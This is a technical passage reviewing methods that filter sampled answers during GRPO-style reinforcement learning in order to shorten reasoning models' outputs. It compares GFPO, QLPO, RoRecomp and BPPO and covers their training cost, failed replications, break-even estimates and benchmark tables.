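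Gao and colleagues' figures for mathematics allow a rough estimate of the time needed to sample 16 answers and keep eight. Suppose a GRPO step with eight answers takes 100 units of time, of which generation takes 72, scoring 5 and updating 23. With 16 answers, scoring takes 10 units, and updating on the eight kept still takes 23. The whole step takes 177 units if generation time doubles to 144, or 105 if idle capacity absorbs all the extra generation. Training on all 16 answers would add another 23 units in either case.

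Shrivastava and colleagues report 7 per cent more training time for the 2026 version of GFPO, which is near the bottom of this range. Spare capacity may explain part of the small increase. The filtered model's answers also became shorter than GRPO's, which sped up the later steps.

Discarding an answer saves time in the update only if the software removes it from the batch. A program that just sets the answer's advantage to zero may still process the whole answer. GFPO's formula doesn't mask the KL penalty or entropy bonus, so removing the discarded answers also removes their small contribution to those terms.

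### A few long answers hold up the batch

In ordinary synchronous training, the update can't start until the longest answer is complete. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of the answers in their runs were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Processors that finished their short answers were left idle. Using this spare capacity to generate extra answers can add little to the cost of training, as long as they don't delay the update.

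RollPacker, a system by Gao and colleagues, shortens the wait by starting more problems and answers than it needs. A normal step uses 128 problems with eight answers each. In most steps, called short rounds, RollPacker instead starts 160 problems with ten answers each. It keeps the first eight answers to finish for each problem, and the first 128 problems to reach eight finished answers. The other problems go into a queue. Once the queue holds 128, RollPacker runs a long round, in which every answer can run to the full limit.

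On a programming dataset, this scheduling cut the longest answer in short rounds by a factor of up to 8.9. Its effect on total training time grew with the length limit:

| Model size and length limit | Speed-up from scheduling alone | Speed-up from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 8,000 tokens | 1.30 | 2.03 |
| 14 billion, 16,000 tokens | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 32 billion, 32,000 tokens | 2.21 | 2.56 |

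The other gains came mainly from scoring answers while the model was still generating others, and from using idle processors to start the update early. Validation scores stayed close to those of ordinary training.

Gao and colleagues describe RollPacker's scheduling as a change in the order of the problems that leaves the distribution of training samples intact. Every deferred problem does return in a long round, but the distribution of answers shifts slightly. Short rounds keep the first eight of ten answers to finish, which are roughly the eight shortest, and leave the other two out of the update. This is a mild shortest-k filter, with kept answers averaging about the 41st length percentile. Keeping the shortest six of eight, which average about the 39th, barely shortened answers in the Phi-4 experiment, so a large side effect on length seems unlikely.

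A length filter could use the same method to reduce the number of tokens generated. If the model writes all the answers to a problem at once and at the same speed, the first k to finish are the k shortest, and the system can stop the rest. In the earlier example, the filter kept four of eight answers, and all eight together took 83,000 tokens. If the system stops when the fourth answer finishes, at 8,000 tokens, the model writes only 58,000 tokens, of which 26,000 are in kept answers and 32,000 in abandoned ones. The wait also ends after 8,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

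GFPO as published ranks complete answers, so it does not make this saving. Ranking by reward per token rules it out because an unfinished answer has no reward yet, and the adaptive filter rules it out because it needs the rewards of all 16 answers to judge difficulty. Gholipour and colleagues describe APRIL, a method that also starts extra answers and stops once enough are complete, but saves the unfinished ones and continues them in a later step. That suits a developer who wants to keep the long answers, but a length filter would discard them later.

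Starting extra answers doesn't always save much time. When Gao and colleagues increased only the number of answers per problem, generation time fell substantially only once they started 12 for every eight they kept, because some difficult problems produce long answers nearly every time. Memory is another constraint. A processor stores intermediate results for every token generated so far, and with too many long answers it has to pause some and resume them later. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token limit, these interruptions were up to 1.79 times as frequent in short rounds as in long ones. As a result, a short round took 87 per cent of the time of a long one until the researchers spread the model over more processors. The extra short answers in Xu and colleagues' test added almost no time, but memory limits make this less likely for reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens.

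### When shorter answers repay the extra sampling

The extra sampling happens only during training, whereas the finished model saves tokens on every query. The break-even estimate below is arithmetic on the Phi-4 figures, not a published result. The run drew 6,400 problems. Sampling 24 answers instead of eight adds 16 per problem, or about 1.2 billion tokens in total at 12,000 tokens per answer. Keeping the shortest four of 24 saved about 2,000 tokens per answer compared with GRPO, so the savings would offset the extra tokens after about 600,000 queries.

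The same calculation for other filters gives:

| Filter | Extra tokens in training (billions) | Tokens saved per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 610,000 |
| Shortest 4 of 16 | 0.6 | 1,500 | 410,000 |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 1.2 | 2,000 | 610,000 |
| Adaptive, 16 sampled | 0.6 | 1,600 | 380,000 |
| Token efficiency, 8 of 16 | 0.6 | 2,800 | 220,000 |

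Keeping four of 24 sampled answers saves more tokens overall than keeping four of 16 only after about 1.2 million queries. That is a small number for a widely used model. But if a research group trains a model and tests it on only a few thousand queries, the extra sampling would use more tokens than it saves.

The assumption of 12,000 tokens per training answer is probably too high. Under GRPO, answer lengths ranged from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens. If they grew steadily over that range, the average was about 9,000, and keeping four of 24 sampled answers would break even at about 460,000 queries.

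Accounting for other omissions would raise the number of queries needed to break even. The benchmarks consist of hard problems with long answers, and everyday queries are often easier. If a typical answer took 2,000 tokens and the filter cut the same 15 per cent, each query would save 300 tokens, and breaking even would take about four million queries. A developer may also need several runs to find a good setting. At 12,000 tokens per answer, the nine filtered runs in the preprint generated about 12 billion tokens. The best shortest-k filter would take about six million queries to save that many.

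Counting generated tokens also gives every token equal weight, but later tokens in a long answer take more compute because the model has to process more preceding text. Trimming long answers therefore saves somewhat more compute than the token count implies. The count also leaves out the compute needed to score the extra answers, any slowdown from memory limits, and the value to users of a shorter wait. Any loss of accuracy would count against the filter, and the harm to a user from a single wrong answer may outweigh the benefit of saving thousands of tokens.

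The estimate also assumes that the filter shortens answers. When Chen and colleagues tested QLPO, they found that GFPO made the growth in answer length worse, and in that case the compute used for the extra sampling is never recovered.

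## Why keeping the shortest answers can fail to shorten the output

Two research groups have tried the simplest form of GFPO, which samples 16 answers to each problem and trains on the shortest eight. In both cases the answers became longer than they did without the filter. Training on short answers therefore won't reliably produce a model that writes them, though this doesn't prove the Phi-4 results wrong.

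### Longer answers from two small models

Nohara and colleagues wanted to include GFPO in a comparison of length-control methods, so they applied the filter to two models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a base model, trained to predict text but not to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to write long solutions from a stronger reasoning model, much as Phi-4-reasoning did. The baseline was DAPO without a length penalty.

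With both models, answers grew during training and ended up longer than the baseline's. Most of the difference appeared late in the run, and it was larger on the validation problems than on the training ones. Nohara and colleagues then left GFPO out of their main comparison.

Early in training, the length curves seemed to show the filter working, but this was a measurement error because the code averaged the lengths after filtering. If a model writes 16 answers of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 16,000 tokens, the true mean is 8,500 tokens, but the shortest eight average only 4,500. The curve for the filtered run would therefore start 47 per cent too low, before any training.

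The error strengthens the later finding. The GFPO curve leaves out the longest half of the answers and still rises above the baseline, so the real gap must be larger than the plotted one. The error also cannot explain the success on Phi-4, because Shrivastava and colleagues measured the finished models on benchmarks without filtering the answers.

Results from small models also call for caution because answer length can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a filter. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that batch settings alone could reverse the trend in length. When the model answered 512 problems at a time and the optimiser processed them in batches of 32, answers became shorter and scores fell. When both numbers were 64, answers grew steadily and scores held up. In the run where answers shrank, the mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and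 by the training software also grew.

### Longer answers from a 32-billion-parameter model

Chen and colleagues compared GFPO with their own filter, QLPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems, using GFPO to keep the shortest eight of 16 sampled answers made the outputs grow even longer. They show this in training curves but leave GFPO out of their benchmark tables, so its effect on benchmark lengths and accuracy is unclear.

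Ordinary GRPO behaved differently on this model than on Phi-4-reasoning:

| Benchmark | Mean length before GRPO | Mean length after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 921 | 341 |
| MATH-500 | 2,574 | 862 |
| OlympiadBench | 2,943 | 1,397 |
| GPQA | 1,082 | 1,455 |
| AIME 2024 | 2,909 | 1,880 |

GRPO shortened the answers on four of the five benchmarks, while accuracy rose on all of them. A shortest-k filter weakens any length bias in GRPO's update, which probably helped on Phi-4-reasoning. On Qwen2.5-32B, the update seems to have favoured shorter answers, at least by the end of training, so the filter would have weakened a useful bias. This can't be the full explanation, because unfiltered training lengthened the answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the filter still made them longer.

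Excess length reduction (ELR) would also be misleading here, because it only makes sense when GRPO has lengthened the answers. Suppose a filtered version of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 1,500 tokens on MATH-500. Its ELR would be (862 − 1,500)/(862 − 2,574), or +37 per cent, although its answers would be 74 per cent longer than GRPO's average of 862 tokens.

### Could the failures be chance?

Both groups tested the mildest of the filters that sample extra answers. It had cut the average length by only 8 per cent in a single run on Phi-4-reasoning. Chen and colleagues repeated ordinary GRPO with three random seeds on two other models, and the standard deviation of the mean length was about 12 per cent of the mean for each model. If other runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 16 per cent, twice the reduction that both groups were trying to reproduce.

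It would therefore be unsurprising if the filter did not shorten the output. An increase on all three models is harder to dismiss, but if the filter had no effect, all three independent comparisons would show longer output one time in eight. Neither group reports repeated runs of GFPO, so chance remains a possible explanation. However, the gap that Nohara and colleagues saw appeared late and widened, which looks more like a systematic drift.

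### Discarding long failures removes a penalty

Nohara and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the filter fails because it discards long wrong answers. Training would normally penalise those answers, and that penalty may keep length under control.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze similarly objects to a related rule in DAPO, which drops answers that exceed the length limit, because dropping an answer from the update does not discourage the model from writing it. The finished model has no filter, so users see all its answers, including the kind that training ignored. kalomaze accepts that dropping long answers may sometimes lead the model to favour shorter ones by accident, but sees no reason to count on it.

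The blog's practical evidence is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that used this rule and saw training rewards rise while benchmark results got worse. The Open-R1 team blamed small batches. kalomaze suspects the filter, since harder problems usually need longer answers, but concedes that too many other things could have caused the decline to be sure. The DAPO rule computes advantages before dropping the long answers, whereas GFPO computes them afterwards, so Open-R1's result applies only partly to GFPO.

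### An example with eight answers

This example, with invented lengths, shows how discarding long wrong answers can matter. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one problem. The four right answers are 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens long, and the four wrong ones are 5,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 16,000.

Now imagine an idealised update. The model chooses among these eight complete answers with equal probability, and training can raise or lower the probability of each one separately. A small step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. The change in the model's average length then has the same sign as the mean of advantage times length over the kept answers:

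$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}A_iL_i=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here *S* is the kept set, $L_i$ is the length of answer *i*, *p* is the share of kept answers that are right, and the bars mark averages within the kept set. The right-hand side follows from GRPO's advantages for two-valued rewards, which are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. Discarded answers have zero advantage, so they contribute nothing.

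With lengths in thousands of tokens, and rewards of +1 and −1, the results are:

| Answers kept | Mean length, right | Mean length, wrong | Push on average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 7.5 | 11.25 | −1.9 |
| Shortest six | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Shortest four | 6 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Top six by reward per token | 7.5 | 15 | −3.5 |

Without a filter, the update shortens the answers, because the wrong ones are longer on average and training makes them less likely. Keeping the shortest six discards only the wrong answers of 14,000 and 16,000 tokens, but this removes the entire shortening effect. Nohara and colleagues proposed this mechanism. Keeping the shortest four lengthens the answers, even though every kept answer is shorter than the group's average of 9,375 tokens. The only wrong answer left has 5,000 tokens and the right ones average 6,000, so the update moves probability toward longer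 answers.

Discarding long right answers instead strengthens the push toward shorter output. If training dropped only the right answer of 12,000 tokens and kept the other seven answers, the push would go from −1.9 to −2.6. A shortest-k filter discards both right and wrong long answers, so its net effect on length depends on the model and the problem.

The sign can also depend on a single answer. If the shortest wrong answer had 7,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the shortest four answers would give −0.4 instead of +0.4. The sign depends on whether the kept wrong answers are longer than the kept right ones. The filter is therefore more likely to lengthen the output of a model that often fails by guessing quickly than that of a model that fails by rambling.

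Ranking by reward per token pushes most strongly towards shorter answers here, because it keeps the two longest failures. This matches the order of the results on Phi-4-reasoning.

Real models often write longer answers when they are wrong. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, the distilled model that Nohara and colleagues used averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. On two others, its wrong answers were about twice as long as its right ones. These averages mix easy and hard problems, so they exaggerate the difference within a single problem. Still, a filter that removes the longer half of each group probably removes a large share of this model's wrong answers.

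In Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the average length grew even though the wrong answers were longer, a case in which the idealised update predicts that ordinary GRPO will shorten answers. The idealised update adjusts each answer separately, but a real model can't, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. Being rewarded for long working on a hard problem may make it write more on every problem. The example shows how a filter can remove or reverse one pressure on length, but not what a whole training run will do.

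### A different explanation from the QLPO paper

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues give much the same reason for GFPO's failure as Nohara and colleagues, namely that the filter ignores the negative signal from wrong answers. Their detailed analysis then takes a different line. It starts from the *token-weighted advantage*, which is the average advantage over all the tokens in the kept set:

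$$\bar A_{\text{tok}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}L_iA_i}{\sum_{i\in S}L_i}$$

The advantages of the kept answers add up to zero, but their average over all tokens can be negative, because longer answers get more weight and the wrong ones may contain more tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that the update then makes short answers as a whole less likely, so the model shifts towards the longer answers that the filter discarded.

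The numerator of this formula is the same sum as in the idealised update, so the two quantities always have the same sign. But they lead to opposite predictions, because a negative value means answers get shorter in the idealised update and longer in Chen and colleagues' account.

In the eight-answer example, the token-weighted advantage comes out as follows:

| Answers kept | Token-weighted advantage |
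|---|---|
| All eight | −0.20 |
| Shortest six | 0 |
| Shortest four | +0.08 |
| Shortest four, with the 5,000-token failure at 7,000 | −0.07 |
| Top six by reward per token | −0.35 |
| QLPO, four of eight | −0.50 |

QLPO mainly keeps short right answers and long wrong ones. Here it would keep the right answers of 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and the wrong ones of 14,000 and 16,000. Its token-weighted advantage is the most negative in the table, yet Chen and colleagues report that it shortens answers on every model they tested. Ranking by reward per token also gives a strongly negative value, and that filter produced the largest cuts in length on Phi-4-reasoning. A negative token-weighted advantage therefore can't be enough to make answers longer. The effect also depends on which lengths carry the negative weight, because the update pushes the model away from long answers when long failures carry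 it.

The token-weighted advantage tends to be negative in ordinary training as well. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tracked the training loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and no length filter. With per-token averaging, the loss stayed far above zero. Before the update changes the model's probabilities, this loss equals minus the token-weighted advantage, so the advantage must have been negative for most of training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers being systematically longer than right ones. With per-answer averaging, the loss stayed close to zero.

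Chen and colleagues' account could still be right in a narrower form, in which a negative token-weighted advantage does harm only when all the kept answers are short. In the idealised update it can't do harm even then, because the advantages add up to zero and any probability that the short wrong answers lose goes to the short right ones. In a neural network, however, lowering the probability of a token makes every alternative at that point more likely, including some that may lead to long answers, so probability could move from short answers to long ones. The token-weighted advantage does not measure this shift, and Chen and colleagues do not report that advantage for the failed run.

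Cases like the modified example, with the failure at 7,000 tokens, would distinguish between the two explanations. All four kept answers in that example are short, and the value is negative. Leakage becomes the better explanation if groups like this one dominate a run and answers grow, whereas the idealised update is closer to the truth if answers grow mainly when the kept failures are shorter than the kept successes.

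### How the three set-ups differ

The successful experiment and the failures differ in many ways at once:

| Setting | Shrivastava and colleagues | Nohara and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters | 14 billion | 1.7 and 1.5 billion | 32 billion |
| Earlier training on long solutions | Yes | Only the distilled model | No |
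| Reward | Depends on length, with a repetition penalty | Right or wrong | Correctness |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Problems per step | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Training steps | 100 | 480 in the distilled model's main runs | Not given |
| Answers with the filter | Shorter | Longer | Longer |

All three groups averaged the loss per token, so that choice cannot explain the disagreement. Several of the differences, taken alone, also cannot explain both failures.

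Model size alone doesn't explain why the filter worked on Phi-4-reasoning but failed on other models, since it failed on both smaller and larger ones. Earlier training on long solutions doesn't explain the difference either, because the distilled model had that training and its answers still grew.

A lack of variety in length doesn't explain the failure either, because the filter also failed on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers varied much more in length than the distilled model's. Nohara and colleagues measured how much the lengths of answers to a single problem varied at the start of unfiltered training. The standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled model.

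A KL penalty is not sufficient to make a shortest-k filter work. Chen and colleagues list a coefficient ten times as large as the one in the Phi-4 runs, and the filter did not shorten the answers. The penalty might still matter on small models. Shrivastava and colleagues say that a shortest-k filter relies on it, and Nohara and colleagues had switched it off in their small-model runs.

It is also unclear how the penalty would limit length. It should resist growth only if the reference model writes shorter answers. However, the formula in the GFPO preprint compares the model with the version that sampled the current answers, which changes during training. This penalty would slow each step without pulling the model back towards its original length. The formula may be a mistake, since GRPO normally uses a fixed reference.

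The learning rate has the same problem as the KL penalty. Nohara and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than in the Phi-4 runs, whereas Chen and colleagues used the same rate as in those runs.

The number of steps is harder to rule out. The small models drifted mostly in the later stages of training, and Shrivastava and colleagues may have stopped their Phi-4 runs, at 100 steps, before a similar drift could begin. A shortest-k filter has nothing to halt such a drift, because its cutoff rises as the answers get longer. If the filtered run on the distilled model also lasted 480 steps, its higher learning rate and extra steps together would have let the parameters move up to 48 times as far as in the Phi-4 runs.

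In the successful set-up, Shrivastava and colleagues used a reward that depended on length, while both failed set-ups, as far as their descriptions go, rewarded only correctness. But the length-dependent part is not an obvious cause of the success. It lowers the scores only of very long correct answers, most of which the filter discards anyway, and among short wrong answers it gives longer ones higher scores, which would work against brevity.

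The repetition penalty is a better candidate because, unlike a plain reward, it still gives the model something to learn from when all eight kept answers are right. If repetitive text accounted for much of the growth in Phi-4-reasoning's answers, the penalty could explain why the filter worked on that model, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not run the filter without it.

Other differences between the experiments fit the results equally well. Only Shrivastava and colleagues describe an entropy bonus and a modified clipping rule. Also, all three models on which the filter failed are Qwen models or derived from one. In the 2026 version of the GFPO paper, Shrivastava and colleagues report that the method worked across model sizes and families. This counts against an explanation based on Phi-4 alone, but it doesn't establish which settings the method needs.

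### Experiments that could isolate the cause

No published experiment appears to isolate why the filter failed. The most useful test would repeat the Phi-4 set-up that worked, replacing only its reward with a plain right-or-wrong score. If answers then grew longer than under GRPO with the same plain reward, the method would need the original reward to work. Adding back only the repetition penalty would show whether that part was responsible. The runs should continue well past 100 steps and use several random seeds, because a late drift or an unlucky run could otherwise lead to the wrong conclusion.

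To test Nohara and colleagues' suspicion, a developer could keep the shortest eight answers as before, but also return the discarded wrong answers to the update with negative advantages. The long right answers would still be left out. If this restored the shortening on the two small models, the missing penalty on long wrong answers would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. The total penalty on wrong answers should be the same in both runs, so that a stronger overall penalty could not explain the result.

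*Balanced aggregation*, a method from Huang and colleagues, offers a direct test of the token-weighted account. It averages the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in that group. With a right-or-wrong reward, the weighted advantages of the two groups then cancel at the start of each update, regardless of answer length. If the filter still lengthened answers under this method, a negative token-weighted advantage could not be the cause.

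Any of these runs should record the lengths of all 16 sampled answers, and the average lengths of the right and wrong answers among the eight kept. Recording all 16 avoids the error in Nohara and colleagues' early curves. The two averages would show whether the filter was favoring shorter or longer outputs at each stage of training, but none of the three groups reports them.

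## Keeping short correct answers and long wrong ones

If a shortest-k filter fails because it discards long wrong answers, the filter should instead keep short correct answers to reinforce and long wrong ones to penalise. Ranking by reward per token already does this under some reward scales, unless correct answers fill the whole kept set.

Experiments with length rewards support judging correctness and length together. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a bonus for short answers produced shorter outputs and higher accuracy when only correct answers could earn it. When wrong answers could earn it too, a short wrong answer and a long correct one received similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers.

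### How QLPO selects answers

QLPO (Quadrant-weighted sampling for Length-aware Policy Optimization), which Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2026, leaves the reward unchanged and selects answers by correctness and length. For each problem:

1. The model samples G answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. The program decides how many right and wrong answers to keep, so that the k kept answers have about the same success rate as all G.
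3. It splits the right answers at their median length into a short half and a long half, and does the same with the wrong answers.
4. It takes most of the right answers from their short half and most of the wrong answers from their long half, choosing at random within each half.
5. The optimiser computes advantages from the k kept answers and carries out an ordinary GRPO update.

A coefficient α sets the strength of the preference. For every short right answer, the program aims to keep α long right ones, and for every long wrong answer, α short wrong ones. If $n^+$ of the G answers are right, the numbers to keep are

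$$N^+=\operatorname{round}\!\left(k\,\frac{n^+}{G}\right),\qquad N^-=k-N^+$$

$$N^+_{\text{short}}=\left\lceil\frac{N^+}{1+\alpha}\right\rceil,\qquad N^-_{\text{long}}=\left\lceil\frac{N^-}{1+\alpha}\right\rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The long right and short wrong answers fill the remaining places. (Chen and colleagues write K for the number sampled and M for the number kept.)

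In the earlier eight-answer example, QLPO with G = 8, k = 4 and α = 1/3 keeps the answers of 4,000, 6,000, 14,000 and 16,000 tokens. The push on average length is then −5.0, compared with −1.9 when training uses all eight answers.

If the filtered group keeps the full group's success rate, its advantages stay about the same size. PODS, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead favours an even split between right and wrong answers.

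Because of rounding, QLPO with eight places and α = 1/3 keeps a long right answer only if at least four places go to right answers. It therefore drops the entire longer half of the right answers on any problem that the model solves in six or fewer of 16 attempts. If 15 of the 16 answers are right, the formula rounds their 7.5 places up to eight and drops the only wrong answer, so the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

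### QLPO's results on five models

Chen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, kept eight, and compared QLPO with GRPO on eight answers. The table averages their results over GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, GPQA and AIME 2024:

| Model | Length before training | Length, GRPO | Length, QLPO | Fewer tokens than GRPO (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, QLPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
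| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 8,500 | 12,420 | 8,090 | 35 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7,950 | 9,260 | 6,750 | 27 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,470 | 2,100 | 1,070 | 49 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,090 | 1,190 | 850 | 28 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7,550 | 6,770 | 5,100 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.0 |

QLPO made the answers of all five models shorter than they were before training. This included Qwen2.5-32B, whose answers the same team found became longer with GFPO. GRPO had lengthened the answers of only two models, so QLPO does more than prevent length inflation.

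The abstract's range of 30 to 70 per cent fits individual benchmarks better than whole models, whose average answer length fell by 25 to 49 per cent. Average accuracy barely changed, although the strongest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost 1.5 points on OlympiadBench and 1.2 on AIME 2024.

The results are unlikely to come from one lucky run. Chen and colleagues trained two of the models with three random seeds each. Mean length fell from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2,095 to 1,071 on Qwen2.5-3B. These decreases are about three and six times their standard errors, respectively.

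One length figure looks odd. DeepScaleR-1.5B's GPQA answers averaged 27,758 tokens after GRPO, close to the limit of about 32,000, yet Chen and colleagues state that at most 0.1 per cent of answers reached the limit. An error in the GPQA figure would not explain the shortening, because leaving GPQA out would increase the model's average reduction in answer length from 35 to 50 per cent.

On DeepScaleR-1.5B, wrong answers became 38 per cent shorter and right ones 23 per cent shorter, as expected from a method that concentrates its penalties on long wrong answers. In smaller tests outside text mathematics, answers became about 42 per cent shorter on geometry problems with diagrams and 25 per cent shorter on programming, with accuracy similar to GRPO's.

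### The comparison at equal sampling budget

QLPO generates twice as many answers as the GRPO baseline, so the extra sampling might have caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues checked this by running GRPO on all 16 answers, a control missing from the Phi-4 experiments:

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Mean length | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, 8 sampled and 8 used | 58.4 | 12,419 | 1.00 |
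| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, 16 sampled and 16 used | 58.2 | 14,734 | 2.13 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | QLPO, 16 sampled and 8 used | 58.4 | 8,090 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO, 8 sampled and 8 used | 43.0 | 2,095 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO, 16 sampled and 16 used | 43.3 | 2,315 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLPO, 16 sampled and 8 used | 43.4 | 1,071 | 1.13 |

Training on eight selected answers out of 16 gave outputs 45 per cent shorter on DeepScaleR-1.5B and 54 per cent shorter on Qwen2.5-3B than training on all 16, with almost the same accuracy. Extra sampling alone did not shorten answers, and the small increases in length under 16-answer GRPO could be random variation between runs.

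The ordinary eight-answer run also serves as a control for discarding half the answers at random. Given both controls, the choice of which answers to keep is the likely cause of the shortening.

Across the five models, QLPO took between 8 per cent less and 16 per cent more training time than eight-answer GRPO. Qwen2.5-32B trained faster with QLPO because its answers became short enough during the run to offset the time spent on the extra samples.

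### How strong the preference should be

In tests on DeepScaleR-1.5B, sampling 1.5 times as many answers as QLPO kept gave little benefit. Sampling twice as many worked well, and going further added little. Chen and colleagues explain that a small pool offers too little variety. The gains may level off because QLPO chooses at random within each half of the pool. Enlarging the pool barely changes the average length of its shorter half, whereas a shortest-k filter with fixed k becomes stricter as the pool grows.

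Setting α to 1 removes the preference for length, while setting it to 0 discards the longer half of the correct answers and the shorter half of the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues consider the 0 setting too aggressive because it may discard long solutions that the model should learn from and so reduce accuracy.

When eight answers are kept, however, α = 0 and α = 1/3 differ in only one or two of their choices in any group with both right and wrong answers. On a problem the model mostly solves, α = 0 replaces a long right answer. On a problem it mostly fails, α = 0 replaces a short wrong answer, because α = 1/3 already drops the long right ones. Chen and colleagues' explanation therefore can't apply to the harder problems, where any harm would come from no longer penalising short wrong answers.

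### RoRecomp and its second kind of batch

Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *RoRecomp*, had already combined short right answers with long wrong ones. Their method, Rollout Response Recomposition, first computes advantages from all the sampled answers, then puts the shortest 80 per cent of the right answers and the longest 80 per cent of the wrong ones into *priority batches*. In the eight-answer example, this would drop the 12,000-token right answer and the 5,000-token wrong one, giving a push of −3.7.

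RoRecomp saves the leftover answers in a buffer and later trains on them in *compensation batches*. The probability of such a batch at step *t* of a run of *T* steps is

$$p=\max\left(0.2,\ \frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}\right)$$

It starts at 1, falls to one half halfway through training, and stays at 0.2 from about 70 per cent of the way. The model therefore trains on nearly all the answers early on and develops a stronger preference for brevity later. One drawback is that an older version of the model wrote the buffered answers. Gholipour and colleagues list such stale data among the main hazards of efficient training, because the update may need to correct for the difference between the two versions.

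Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with these results:

| Starting model | Length, GRPO | Length, RoRecomp | Fewer tokens (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, RoRecomp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 997 | 721 | 27.7 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,408 | 2,095 | 52.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,161 | 2,304 | 44.6 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
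| Qwen3-8B | 8,058 | 5,929 | 26.4 | 72.8 | 73.6 |

The GRPO baseline used one of Dr. GRPO's corrections for length bias, so removing that bias can't account for the difference. For the last three models, training also cut answers off at 8,192 tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this baseline alone reduced the average length from 11,993 to 4,408 tokens, and RoRecomp then halved that.

The gain in accuracy on Qwen3-8B comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the score rose from 49.1 to 60.2 per cent. The average over the other five benchmarks fell by 1.3 points.

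The same idea worked on a model that searches for information. The model made 3.3 tool calls per question instead of 6.2, and its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the reference answers, rose from 51.5 to 52.2 per cent.

Li and colleagues varied the share of answers in the priority batches on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Share of right and wrong answers given priority | Accuracy (%) | Mean length |
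|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.1 | 921 |
| 70% | 48.0 | 1,711 |
| 80% | 48.2 | 2,095 |
| 90% | 49.3 | 2,979 |
| GRPO, no selection | 49.1 | 4,408 |

They prefer 80 per cent, but giving priority to 90 per cent cut length by about a third with no loss of accuracy. When they instead kept 80 per cent of the answers and discarded the rest, accuracy dropped sharply after 80 steps and ended at 42 per cent. The discarded long correct answers and short wrong ones evidently mattered, although the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

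### BPPO trains on one pair per problem

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, kept short wrong answers instead of long wrong ones. They had compared the gradients from different answers to the same problem. The gradients from two right answers usually pointed in similar directions, as did those from two wrong answers, but the gradients from a right and a wrong answer pointed in clearly different directions. Much of a large group of answers therefore seemed redundant.

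Binary Prefix Policy Optimization (BPPO) computes advantages from the full group, then updates the model on only the shortest correct answer and the shortest wrong one. It uses only the beginning of each, up to half the average answer length. BPPO skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

Zhao and colleagues trained each setting three times. With 16 answers sampled per problem, the results were:

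| Problems and model | Length, GRPO | Cut from prefixes alone (%) | Cut from the shortest pair alone (%) | Cut from both (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, BPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 263 | 3.6 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 76.6 | 75.9 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 375 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| Geometry3K, Qwen3-VL-4B | 3,066 | 2.0 | 40.3 | 45.7 | 48.9 | 48.9 |

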